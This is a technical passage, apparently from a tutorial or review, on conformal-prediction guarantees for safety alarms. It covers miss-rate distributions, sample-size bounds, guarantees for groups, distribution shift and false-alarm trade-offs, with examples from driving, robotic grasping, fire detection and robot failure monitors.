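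A later result supports the conjecture. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that if a method's error limit holds for all exchangeable data, it must also hold for every fixed collection of cases that arrive in random order. The paper does not discuss alarms, but its result can be applied to the nine cases. Suppose an alarm has a more than 50% chance of staying silent at the 80-metre prediction, and that all ten predictions belong to unsafe situations and arrive in random order. The 80-metre case has a 1/10 chance of coming last, so the alarm has a more than 5% chance of missing the last case.

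The alarm receives the same ten numbers whether or not the new situation is safe, so even in a safe situation it must sound at the 80-metre prediction at least half the time. The same holds for any other new prediction, which gives the 50% in Proposition 2. The conjecture is therefore true for every alarm whose limit on misses must hold for all exchangeable data.

That claim is false if the limit has to hold only for independent and identically distributed cases. *Set and functional prediction* (Vovk, 2025) gives an example about predicting a sequence of zeros and ones that carries over to alarms. Before seeing any unsafe cases, the designer picks a cutoff of 20 metres. If all nine past unsafe cases had predictions of 20 metres or less, the alarm sounds only when the new prediction is also 20 metres or less. Otherwise it always sounds.

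Let p be the probability that an unsafe situation has a prediction above 20 metres. The alarm misses a new unsafe case only if its prediction is above 20 metres and the nine earlier ones are not, which has probability p(1 − p)⁹. This probability is at most 3.9%, reached at p = 0.1, so the alarm is 0.05-safe whatever p is. If the predictor always puts unsafe situations at or below 20 metres and safe ones above, this alarm gives no false alarms, while a rank-based alarm with nine cases would sound in at least half of the safe situations.

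The same alarm can fail when the data are exchangeable but not independent. If exactly one of the ten unsafe cases has a high prediction and its position is random, there is a 10% chance that it comes last, in which case the alarm misses it.

With independent cases and a cutoff chosen in advance, seven unsafe cases would be enough for a 5% limit, compared with 19 for the standard method. Vovk shows that, in a related measure of the evidence against a label, the average gain from the stronger assumption of independence is at most a factor of e, about 2.7, and leaves open whether that gain is usable in practice. The alarm's designer would have to guess a good cutoff without seeing any unsafe cases. If even one of the seven had a prediction above the cutoff, the alarm would sound all the time.

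## What the guarantee averages over

A carmaker that sets its alarm with Algorithm 1 can promise a miss rate of at most 5%, but only as an average. The average covers all the sets of past cases that could have determined the threshold, and every kind of unsafe situation. The guarantee also assumes that future situations come from the same population as past ones. A driver has one alarm and may drive mostly in the rain, so that driver's miss rate can be well above 5%.

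### One alarm from one set of cases

Suppose many carmakers each record 30 unsafe situations and set their alarms to sound whenever the surrogate score, here a predicted gap, is at or below the highest score among those 30. By chance, one carmaker's threshold is 14 metres and another's is 22, so their alarms have different true miss rates. An alarm's true miss rate is the share of all future unsafe situations that score above its threshold. Over all the carmakers, these rates average 1/31, or about 3.2%.

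If the cases are independent and no two scores are equal, we can calculate how much the rates vary. An alarm misses more than 5% of unsafe situations exactly when none of its 30 past cases came from the 5% with the highest scores. Each case has a 95% chance of coming from outside that group, so the probability is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. About one carmaker in five would therefore sell an alarm that misses more than 5% of unsafe situations, and about one in 24 would sell an alarm that misses more than 10%.

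More generally, if an alarm sounds for every score up to the j-th highest of M past scores, its miss rate follows the Beta(j, M + 1 − j) distribution, whose average is j/(M + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by replacing each score with the share of the population that scores lower. These shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever predictor produced the scores, and a Beta distribution gives the position of the j-th highest of M such numbers. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk's 2012 paper.

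| Unsafe cases | Alarm sounds up to | Average miss rate | Chance of more than 5% | Chance of more than 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Highest score | 5.0% | 38% | 14% |
| 30 | Highest score | 3.2% | 21% | 4% |
| 100 | Fifth highest | 5.0% | 44% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 50th highest | 5.0% | 48% | Almost 0 |

An alarm calibrated on more cases is likely to have a miss rate closer to the average. But if the average is 5%, nearly half of alarms will still have a miss rate above 5%, most of them only slightly. When Sandireddy calibrated fire detectors on 200 random halves of 4,306 images, the detection rate had a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a detector calibrated on a single split could miss slightly more fires than its target allows.

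How much this variation matters depends on how often someone calibrates. If a hospital chain calibrates a separate alarm in each of 500 hospitals, the good and bad thresholds largely balance out in the total number of misses. A carmaker that calibrates once and copies the threshold into a million cars gives them all the same miss rate, and with 30 calibration cases there is a 4% chance that this rate is above 10%.

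The average requires only exchangeability, but the Beta distribution requires independence. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. Suppose we shuffle 31 recorded unsafe cases, set the alarm from the first 30 and test it on the last. The first 30 determine which case is left, so the alarm is certain either to catch it or to miss it. The average miss rate over all shuffles is still 1/31, because the highest score comes last in one shuffle in 31.

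Even independent cases may not be enough if the same ones both train the scoring rule and set the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a deliberately artificial rule for which such a method, with a 5% error limit, makes no errors with most calibration sets but gets every new case wrong with nearly 5% of them. Feldman and colleagues reuse unsafe examples in this way in the drone alarm they built from human feedback, and they guarantee only that the alarm meets its limit on average.

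### Does a confident guarantee need far more data?

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo and colleagues compare their guarantee with one that holds at high confidence for a single alarm. Their method needs a number of unsafe cases proportional to 1/ε. They say the standard analysis of the high-confidence guarantee requires a number proportional to 1/ε², which would be far more when ε is small.

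Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality. If an alarm misses a certain share of M unsafe cases, then with confidence 1 − δ its true miss rate is at most that share plus √(ln(1/δ) / 2M). Even if the alarm missed none of them, keeping this bound within ε would require

M ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, this gives 599.1, so 600 cases.

Luo and colleagues call this the tightest bound possible up to constants. That is fair for miss rates near 50%, where the number of misses varies most, but the bound is far too loose for miss rates near zero, as it was for an agent's failure-free runs. An alarm that sounds for any score up to the highest of M scores has a true miss rate above ε with probability (1 − ε)ᴹ, the same formula as for those runs. It therefore also requires about 3/ε cases for 95% confidence.

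| Limit on misses | Cases for an average guarantee | Cases for 95% confidence, alarm set at the highest score | Cases by Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

Requiring 95% confidence takes about three times as many cases as the average guarantee, however small ε is. The paper's comparison greatly overstates how much data the average guarantee saves. The average guarantee's more important advantage is that it holds for exchangeable cases, while the 59-case guarantee needs independent ones.

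Luo and colleagues also say their guarantee has the advantage of always holding, rather than holding with probability 1 − δ. This is true of the calibration procedure, but if the maker used 30 cases, the buyer of a single alarm still has a 21% chance of getting one that misses more than 5%.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, had already turned this exact calculation into a general method. Neyman–Pearson classification limits the more serious of two errors, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy, and then makes the other as rare as possible. The method is an "umbrella" because it works with any model that produces a score. For an alarm, it has four steps:

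1. Split the past unsafe cases into two halves at random. Train the scoring model on one half together with the safe cases.
2. Score the n unsafe cases in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, consider an alarm that sounds up to the k-th lowest score. Calculate an upper limit on the probability that its true miss rate exceeds ε: v(k) = Σ C(n, j)(1 − ε)ʲ εⁿ⁻ʲ, where the sum runs from j = k to n and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n.
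4. Use the smallest k for which v(k) ≤ δ.

For the highest score, v(n) is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gives the same minimums as in the table above. If the predictor already exists, step 1 is unnecessary and all the unsafe cases can help set the threshold. With 100 cases, the alarm sounds for scores up to the second-highest instead of the fifth-highest, and with 1,000, up to the 39th-highest instead of the 50th.

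Tong and colleagues swap the minimums for two other settings. The correct minimums are 29 cases for a 10% limit at 95% confidence and 45 cases for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. The algorithm is still in use. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data in multi-dimensional arrays, with a default limit of 10% at 90% confidence, which requires 22 cases.

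Tong and colleagues also tested the common practice of choosing a threshold with an error rate of no more than 5% on past cases. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 cases each. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had a true error rate below 5%, and checking them by cross-validation did not help. With the umbrella algorithm, at least 95% of the thresholds met the limit.

This extra confidence brings more false alarms. In the simulation, the scores of the two classes overlapped so much that even the ideal threshold for a 5% miss rate would give a false alarm in about 36% of safe cases. If the designer has 250 unsafe cases to set the threshold, the umbrella algorithm typically raises this to about 46%.

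Unsafe cases are scarce in data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. Of the 6,365 observations that Tong and colleagues used, only 60 preceded the start of a state-led mass killing. Setting aside half of these leaves 30 to set the threshold, so the algorithm cannot support a limit on misses below 7.4% at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggest a 20% limit on misses for political scientists who want false alarms in no more than 40% of the other cases.

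### A low average can hide a dangerous condition

Even if the carmaker knew its alarm's true miss rate exactly, that rate would be an average over situations. Suppose 1,000 unsafe situations include 100 in the rain. The alarm misses 30 of those and 20 of the 900 in dry weather. Its overall miss rate is 5%, but the rate is 30% in the rain and 2.2% in dry weather.

Sandireddy found a milder version of this with the fire detectors. At a 5% target, both met the limit overall but missed too many images that contained only smoke:

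| Image contains | Missed by YOLOv8n | Missed by YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|
| Fire and smoke | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Fire only | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Smoke only | 8.2% | 8.6% |

Better results on the easier images offset worse results on the harder ones in the average. For early warning, the harder images matter more, because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

### Why no alarm can guarantee 5% for every prediction

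A fixed alarm threshold makes it hard to apply the obvious remedy, which is to require a miss rate of at most 5% for every possible prediction. With the threshold fixed, a predicted gap of 12 metres either always sets off the alarm or never does, so the miss rate for that exact prediction is 0% or 100%. It can be 5% only if the alarm has a random element or if the probability also covers the choice of calibration cases.

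With that wider probability, a guarantee for every prediction is possible but useless if it must hold for every distribution of situations and exact predictions never repeat. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) traces this result to earlier papers by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof for prediction sets, and the same argument works for alarms.

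For any prediction, even a reassuring one with a gap of 80 metres, there could be a second world just like ours except that one situation in a million has exactly this prediction and turns out unsafe. In that world, the prediction always means danger, because it practically never occurs otherwise. The guarantee covers that world too, so the alarm must sound at this prediction after at least 95% of calibration sets.

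A designer with 100 past cases can hardly tell the two worlds apart, because the chance that the cases include any of the added situations is at most 1 in 10,000. In our own world, the alarm must therefore sound at this prediction with a probability of at least 94.99%. Making the added situation even rarer brings this figure arbitrarily close to 95%. The same argument applies to any other prediction, so the alarm must sound at least 95% of the time even in safe situations, which is no better than an alarm that ignores the prediction and sounds at random 95% of the time.

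The proof works because the added danger can be confined to a single prediction. If the designer can assume that similar predictions carry similar risks, nearby cases provide evidence about that prediction's risk, but the guarantee then depends on the assumption. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) contrasts this impossibility result with the achievable guarantee for one calibration set.

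### Guarantees for groups

A less ambitious goal is to keep the miss rate at or below 5% in every group that makes up at least 10% of unsafe situations. An overall miss rate of 0.5% is enough, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would amount to at most 0.5%/10%, or 5%, of it. But an alarm with a 0.5% limit needs at least 199 unsafe cases, instead of 19 for a 5% limit, and it will sound more often. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, essentially no method can do better if it has to protect every group of that size.

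It is easier to name the groups in advance and calibrate a separate threshold for each, as the class-conditional method does for each class. A car's alarm would then use one threshold in the rain and another in dry weather, and its average miss rate would stay at or below 5% in each. Someone has to choose the groups before looking at the calibration cases, and the alarm system has to identify which group applies at the time of the warning.

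Each group needs at least 19 unsafe cases of its own for a 5% limit, or 59 for that limit to hold with 95% confidence. If the carmaker distinguishes rain from dry weather, day from night and motorways from city streets, there are eight groups, which together need at least 152 unsafe cases, or 472 for 95% confidence in each group's limit. Rare groups require the most data. If heavy rain accounts for 2% of unsafe situations, finding 19 cases in heavy rain takes about 950 unsafe situations. If only 2% of all situations are unsafe, finding those 950 takes about 47,500 recorded situations.

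The fire camera can't apply a different threshold to each category of image, because the category isn't known beforehand. The designer can still protect all three categories by calculating a threshold for each and using the most sensitive one for every image. This keeps the average miss rate within 5% for each category (smoke only, fire only, and both together), but it causes more false alarms.

Luo and colleagues suggest that future work aim for a guarantee that holds whether or not it is raining, and add that it would have to work with little data. Even that guarantee would average over all kinds of rain, so the alarm could still miss far more than 5% of dangers in heavy rain at night.

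### Alarms that fail together

The guarantee also doesn't determine whether misses occur separately or all at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 meets one unsafe situation a day. If the alarms miss 5% of these situations independently, about 50 will fail each day. If instead the alarms fail only in fog, which hides other vehicles from all the cars on one day in twenty, then all 1,000 fail on that day and none fail on the others. The average miss rate is 5% in both cases.

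The average guarantee holds even when new cases are correlated with each other, because it only requires each new case to be individually exchangeable with the calibration cases. Correlation within the calibration set is a more serious problem. Thirty video frames of one near-collision provide little more information than one frame, and an engineer who counts them as 30 cases will be far too confident in the threshold.

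Luo and colleagues argue that correlated misses need not worry individual drivers, most of whom will have at most one collision. They concede that a company with many vehicles has more reason to worry, and suggest insurance as one way to reduce the risk. For the fleet in the example, the foggy day could bring 1,000 collisions with no warning from the system, so the company would want to know more than the average.

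Luo and colleagues used the Lyft collection of recorded drives to see how strongly failures were correlated in practice. They pooled the recordings, split them at random into calibration and test sets, and repeated this 100 times. They describe the variance of the miss rate as very low because it was below 0.003 at every ε, but the standard deviation was not small in percentage points. The table compares the measured standard deviations with those that random splitting alone would produce if each set had 50 unsafe cases.

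| ε | Measured standard deviation | Expected from random splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.04 | 4.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 0.06 | 3.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.08 | 4.8 points | 5.3 points |
| 0.10 | 4.9 points | 5.9 points |

The expected values come from the beta-binomial distribution, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives for error rates measured on a finite test set. This distribution combines the variation between alarms with the variation from the random selection of test cases. The paper on the Lyft data gives about 50 unsafe calibration cases, and the test sets were of similar size.

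The close match doesn't show whether alarms fail together on the road. Random splitting spreads the drives from any foggy day evenly over both sets. Apart from ties, the number of misses then depends only on how the split divides the ranked scores, so its spread would be the same even if all the high scores came from one storm. Luo and colleagues had also removed the correlation within scenes beforehand by keeping only one trajectory per scene. A more informative test would put all the drives from each day in the same set and check whether the misses fell on a few days.

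Sandireddy's images contain a small example of correlated failure. Two of the images that one detector missed were near-duplicates, so whatever made the detector miss one probably made it miss the other.

### When conditions change

A change in conditions can break even the average guarantee. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of a two-armed robot, lists the causes as changing surroundings, operators who behave differently, worn hardware and drifting sensors. It concludes that its own conformal guarantees do not strictly hold once the robot is in use. An alarm can also change conditions, because people react to it.

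*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that when the distribution changes, the guarantee weakens by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The theorem concerns software that solves optimisation problems, but the same reasoning applies to alarms. If 10% of unsafe situations now involve electric scooters, which did not appear in the past cases, and the rest are as before, an alarm with a 5% limit will miss at most 15% of unsafe situations on average.

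An engineer who knows in advance how large the change could be can calibrate more strictly. To stay within 5% after a change of up to 3 percentage points, the alarm needs a 2% limit, which requires at least 49 unsafe cases instead of 19. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that widens its safety margin for the same reason, using a different measure of distance. The monitor triggers a safety override if any predicted path within the margin breaks the rules.

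It is hard to know how much a shift in the data will raise the miss rate. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that standard detectors registered a shift in all eight prediction tasks it examined, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with how much the conformal guarantee deteriorated. Detecting a shift therefore gives little indication of whether the miss rate has risen to 6% or to 60%. A better predictor of the deterioration was how heavily a model relied on its single most important input, which had a rank correlation of 0.85 with it over 16 tasks.

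#### Collecting and reweighting cases

The simplest response is to collect new unsafe cases under the new conditions. Luo and colleagues consider this practical because most of their experiments used only about 50, though collecting them can take a long time if danger is rare. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) instead use a generative model to produce artificial data for the new environment, and widen the safety margins to allow for the model's errors. They report safe planning under various changes in a simulator.

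When only the mix of known conditions has changed, the engineer can reweight the old cases using a 2019 method by Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas, which Luo and colleagues point to. Suppose 10 of 100 past unsafe cases occurred in the rain, but the car is now going to a city where half of all unsafe cases occur in the rain. Each rainy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each dry case gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The alarm then ranks a new case by the total weight of the past cases above it instead of their number.

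The ten rainy cases now carry as much weight as the other 90, so the threshold depends heavily on a few recordings. By a common measure of effective sample size, the 100 weighted cases are equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also requires the engineer to know the new mix, and it cannot help with snow if none of the past cases occurred in snow.

#### Updating the alarm as it runs

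Online updating does not require anyone to know how the conditions have changed. Sun lists one such method, adaptive conformal inference, as needing no assumption about the distribution of the data, though its guarantee holds only in the long run. After each unsafe situation, it adjusts the level ε that the alarm uses:

new level = old level + γ × (target − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the alarm was silent and 0 if it sounded, and γ is a step size.

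With a target of 0.05 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and each catch raises it by 0.0005, so one miss offsets 19 catches. When the level is zero or below, the alarm always sounds, so it cannot miss. If the level starts at 0.05, the alarm can therefore miss at most 55 of the first 1,000 unsafe situations, however the conditions change.

These misses can still come close together. If the alarm catches 200 unsafe situations in a row, the level rises to 0.15, and a sudden change could then cause 16 misses in a row before the alarm sounds in every situation. The method also requires knowing which situations were actually unsafe, both when the alarm sounded and when it stayed silent, and it can learn only as fast as unsafe situations occur.

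#### Drift certificates

A drift certificate checks whether a system still works well enough to remain in use. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that obtains the correct answers for a small random sample of recent cases. It uses these answers to calculate an upper limit on the system's current error rate. If the limit is too high, the program sends cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version.

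The sample is random, so the calculation needs no assumption about how the conditions changed. With a chosen confidence, the limit holds at every time step, even though the program sets the number of answers to request as it runs.

In one test, the program had to keep a classifier's error rate at or below 20% while tissue images arrived from a series of hospitals with different equipment and the correct answers arrived 50 steps late.

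| Response to changed conditions | Safety violations | Steps to recover | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Adapt the model continuously | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Choose actions without a certificate | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
| Choose actions with a certificate | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Raising an alarm without acting on it used few resources but led to by far the most violations. Adding the certificate to the program increased resource use by about 30% and removed the remaining seven violations. On a collection of drawings, photographs and paintings, the program with the certificate had one violation, compared with 63 for raising an alarm only. Its advantage came from how it responded to the changes, since it did not detect them much sooner in either test.

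These certificates limit the overall error rate, so they do not directly limit the share of unsafe situations that an alarm misses. Limiting that share would require a random sample with enough unsafe cases. A 5% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 59 unsafe cases, even if the alarm misses none. If 2% of situations are unsafe, someone would have to check the outcomes of about 2,950 situations from after the conditions changed to find that many.

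## False alarms and what the experiments measured

Algorithm 1 limits misses but not false alarms. How often the alarm sounds in safe situations depends mainly on how well the surrogate score separates those situations from unsafe ones.

### How far the scores overlap

Suppose a designer has unlimited data and can set the alarm threshold t so that exactly a share ε of unsafe situations score above it. The false-alarm rate is then the share of safe situations that score at or below t:

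false-alarm rate = P(g(Y) ≤ t | safe).

The false alarm rate is 0 if every unsafe situation scores lower than every safe one, and 1 − ε if the two groups have the same distribution of scores. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo and colleagues expect most real systems to fall between these extremes. They point out that even unlimited data cannot improve the best trade-off a score allows.

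Suppose a car's predicted gaps follow bell curves, averaging 8 metres in unsafe situations and 17 metres in safe ones. The table compares two predictors, one with a standard deviation of 3 metres within each group and the other with 2 metres.

| Miss rate ε | Threshold (3 m spread) | False alarms | Threshold (2 m spread) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8 m | 4.3% | 10.6 m | 0.06% |
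| 5% | 12.9 m | 8.8% | 11.3 m | 0.2% |
| 2% | 14.2 m | 17.2% | 12.1 m | 0.7% |
| 1% | 15.0 m | 25.0% | 12.7 m | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 17.3 m | 53.6% | 14.2 m | 7.9% |

As ε shrinks, catching each additional unsafe situation adds more false alarms. With the 3-metre spread, lowering the miss rate from 10% to 5% catches 50 more of every 1,000 unsafe situations and adds 45 false alarms per 1,000 safe ones. Lowering it from 1% to 0.1% catches only 9 more and adds 286 false alarms. The last few unsafe situations are the ones the predictor scores as safest, so the threshold must move far into the range of safe scores to catch them.

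A small calibration set raises the false-alarm rate. With 30 unsafe cases and a 5% target, the alarm sounds at any score up to the highest among those cases. In the same example, it would sound in about 19% of safe situations on average, instead of 8.8%. This is partly because its average miss rate is 3.2%, stricter than the target requires, and partly because the highest of 30 scores varies a lot. When Luo and colleagues varied the number of unsafe driving cases, they found that ε and the false-alarm rate could not both be low with very few cases, as expected from Proposition 2. When they lowered ε only in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of cases, the false-alarm rate stayed low and fairly flat.

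### The driving and grasping experiments

For their driving tests, Luo and colleagues used Trajectron++, an existing program that predicts the paths of road users. The recorded drives came from nuScenes, which has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and from a Lyft collection, which has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds each. The calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft. The researchers averaged the results over 100 random splits.

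The miss rate stayed within the bound of Proposition 1 and was within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε. On nuScenes, the false-alarm rate was generally well below 1%, and the Lyft results were similar. Luo and colleagues expect a predictor trained on more than a small academic data set to do even better.

The false-alarm rate is more informative than the miss rate. Because the splits were random, the average miss rate had to stay within the bound unless the program contained an error. The false-alarm rate could have taken any value, and it measures how well Trajectron++ separated safe and unsafe situations. With one trajectory from each of the 105 nuScenes scenes in the validation split, 50 to 70 unsafe cases would be about half of the calibration set or more. An alarm for near-collisions would have to pick out much rarer events, which may be harder.

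The grasping test used DexNet 4.0, a collection of simulated attempts to pick up objects with a two-fingered gripper. A neural network supplied the surrogate score by estimating the chance of success from the object's shape and the proposed grip. Luo and colleagues calibrated on half the attempts and tested on the other half, again with 100 random splits.

With ε = 0.05, the alarm missed 5% of the failed grips and gave a false alarm for 11% of the successful ones. With ε = 0.10, it missed 10% and gave false alarms for 4%. The predictor with the 3-metre spread has almost the same trade-off, missing 8.8% and giving false alarms for 4.3%. The network therefore separated good grips from bad ones about as well as if its scores for the two groups followed bell curves with averages three standard deviations apart.

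The experiments added increasing amounts of random noise to the score until it was all noise. Misses stayed within the bound throughout, but false alarms rose when noise made up a quarter of the score, and rose further when it made up half. When the score was all noise, the false-alarm rate was between 90% and 95%. This matches the rate of 1 − ε that identical score distributions give for ε between 0.05 and 0.10.

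### Fire and smoke in 4,306 images

Sandireddy measured the same trade-off for two fire and smoke detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s. The test images came from D-Fire, a public collection of 21,527 images that show fire, smoke, both or neither. Many of the images with neither show scenes that people could mistake for fire or smoke. Both detectors had been trained on D-Fire, so Sandireddy used only the 4,306 images that its creators had reserved for testing.

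These detectors draw boxes around anything that looks like fire or smoke, each with its own confidence. An alarm needs one score for the whole image, and Sandireddy compared three ways to calculate it:

- **Highest confidence:** the confidence of the most confident box.
- **Combined boxes:** 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃), where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the confidences of the three most confident boxes.
- **Large boxes only:** the highest confidence among boxes that cover at least 0.1% of the image.

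Three boxes with a confidence of 0.2 each give a score of 0.2 under the first rule and about 0.49 under the second, where several weak signs together raise the score.

Each of the 200 random splits divided the images into two halves with the same mix of categories. The threshold was the standard conformal cutoff computed from the fire and smoke images in one half. Misses and false alarms were measured on the other half.

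The average miss rate was at or just below the target in all 18 combinations of detector, rule and target. It was 9.8% or 9.9% for the 10% target, 4.8% or 4.9% for the 5% target, and 0.9% or 1.0% for the 1% target. As in the driving tests, the random splits made this almost certain. The false-alarm rates varied much more:

| Rule | Detector | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
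| Highest confidence | YOLOv8n | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| Highest confidence | YOLOv5s | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Combined boxes | YOLOv8n | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| Combined boxes | YOLOv5s | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Large boxes only | YOLOv8n | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| Large boxes only | YOLOv5s | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

Halving the permitted misses from 10% to 5% roughly doubled the false alarms, and going from 5% to 1% multiplied them by between 4 and 12. This happened even though images with fire or smoke score higher than images without in about 99% or more of pairs. That figure averages over all pairs, while a strict limit on misses depends on the few fire or smoke images that score lowest.

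Some of those fires score zero because the detector drew no box, even at a confidence of 0.001. Sandireddy's examples include a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset and a faint plume in haze. No threshold above zero can catch them, so they use up part of the permitted misses. If 0.6% of fire and smoke images scored zero, a 1% target would leave 0.4% for the rest, and a 0.5% target would require the alarm to sound for every image. Ignoring small boxes did the most harm at the 1% target because a small box is sometimes the only evidence of a distant fire.

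Most of the false alarms that Sandireddy examined came from things that look like fire or smoke, such as a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp. Several came from hillside cameras where the detector marked a spot near the horizon, and Sandireddy could not rule out that these were distant smoke that nobody had labelled. One of the misses was a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers, which D-Fire counts as smoke.

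Calibration saved users from guessing a threshold, but it did not improve the detectors. With the highest-confidence rule and a fixed threshold of 0.25, YOLOv8n missed 4.3% of fire and smoke images and gave false alarms for 2.4% of the others. Calibrated for a 5% target, it missed slightly more (4.8%) and gave slightly fewer false alarms (2.3%), which is a small shift along the same trade-off.

### Monitors that limit false alarms instead

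A designer can apply the same ranking method to safe cases, and the guarantee then limits how often the system flags a safe case instead. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for phishing detection by calibrating on confirmed legitimate examples. The paper adds that calibration does not improve how the classifier ranks cases.

Many monitors for robots also work this way. A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a small network to spot when such a robot is about to fail. The network gives each step of a run a failure score, and the alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold that changes over the run:

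threshold at step t = μₜ + h × σₜ.

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that step, and σₜ measures how much those scores vary. To find h, the researchers take a calibration set of other successful runs and calculate the furthest each run's score rises above μₜ at any step, in units of σₜ. They choose h so that only a share α of these runs would set off the alarm. If new successful runs are exchangeable with those in the calibration set, at most a share α of them will cause a false alarm, on average over calibration sets.

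This guarantee does not limit how many failures the monitor misses. With α = 0.05, a purely random score would set off the alarm in about 5% of successful runs and about 5% of failed ones, so it would miss about 95% of failures. It would still satisfy the limit on false alarms, just as the noisy grasping score satisfied the limit on misses.

Evidence that the monitor works well therefore has to come from tests. Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures that the monitor catches and the share of successful runs in which it raises no alarm. For a robot model called OpenVLA on simulated tasks, balanced accuracy was 0.852 on familiar tasks and 0.834 on new ones, averaged over false-alarm limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. On a real robot arm, it was between 0.914 and 0.972. These results were the best or nearly the best among the monitors compared. However,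 a balanced accuracy of 0.85 could mean 15% misses and 15% false alarms, or 25% misses and 5% false alarms, so a hospital that needs a miss rate of at most 5% cannot tell from this figure whether the monitor is good enough.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures such thresholds missed. They applied a fixed threshold and a time-varying one to the same failure score, in 14 trials with different divisions of simulated tasks. The table gives the share of failures that had triggered no alarm by the time they became apparent.

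| False-alarm limit | Familiar tasks, fixed threshold | Familiar tasks, time-varying | New tasks, fixed threshold | New tasks, time-varying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 66% | 65% | 74% |
| 20% | 27% | 46% | 38% | 53% |
| 30% | 17% | 29% | 23% | 33% |
| 50% | 8% | 9% | 10% | 13% |

Even a monitor allowed to raise false alarms in up to half of successful runs missed at least 8% of failures or caught them too late. On new tasks, the thresholds also produced more false alarms than the limit allowed. With a limit of 20%, false alarms occurred in 37% of successful runs with the fixed threshold and 31% with the time-varying one.

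Podolinsky and colleagues propose limiting both errors at once. Their method tests candidate thresholds on successful and failed runs, and accepts only those for which the data support both limits with 90% confidence. If no threshold passes, the method returns none, and the developer knows before deployment that the monitor cannot meet the requirements.

With false alarms limited to at most 20% of successful runs, the method could guarantee timely warnings for at least 35% of failures in only 7 of the 14 trials. In terms of ε-safety, that guarantee is a miss limit of 65%. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, the method found no acceptable threshold in any trial. The monitor did better in practice than its guarantee. At the 20% limit, it caught 58% of failures in time on familiar tasks, with false alarms in about 10% of successful runs.

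On familiar tasks, both limits held in every trial where the joint method accepted a threshold. The fixed threshold met its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of trials. This comparison favors the joint method because its figure excludes the trials where it accepted none, and the scores probably overlapped most in those trials.

### How many alarms are true

Someone who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the danger is real. This probability depends on the miss rate m, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate β. By Bayes' rule,

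P(U | alarm) = β(1 − m) / [β(1 − m) + (1 − β)f].

Take the grasping alarm's rates at ε = 0.05, which were 5% misses and 11% false alarms. If the rates stay the same while the base rate changes, 10,000 situations without any intervention would look like this:

| Base rate | Unsafe situations | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 550 | 90% |
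| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 1,089 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9.5 | 1,099 | 0.9% |

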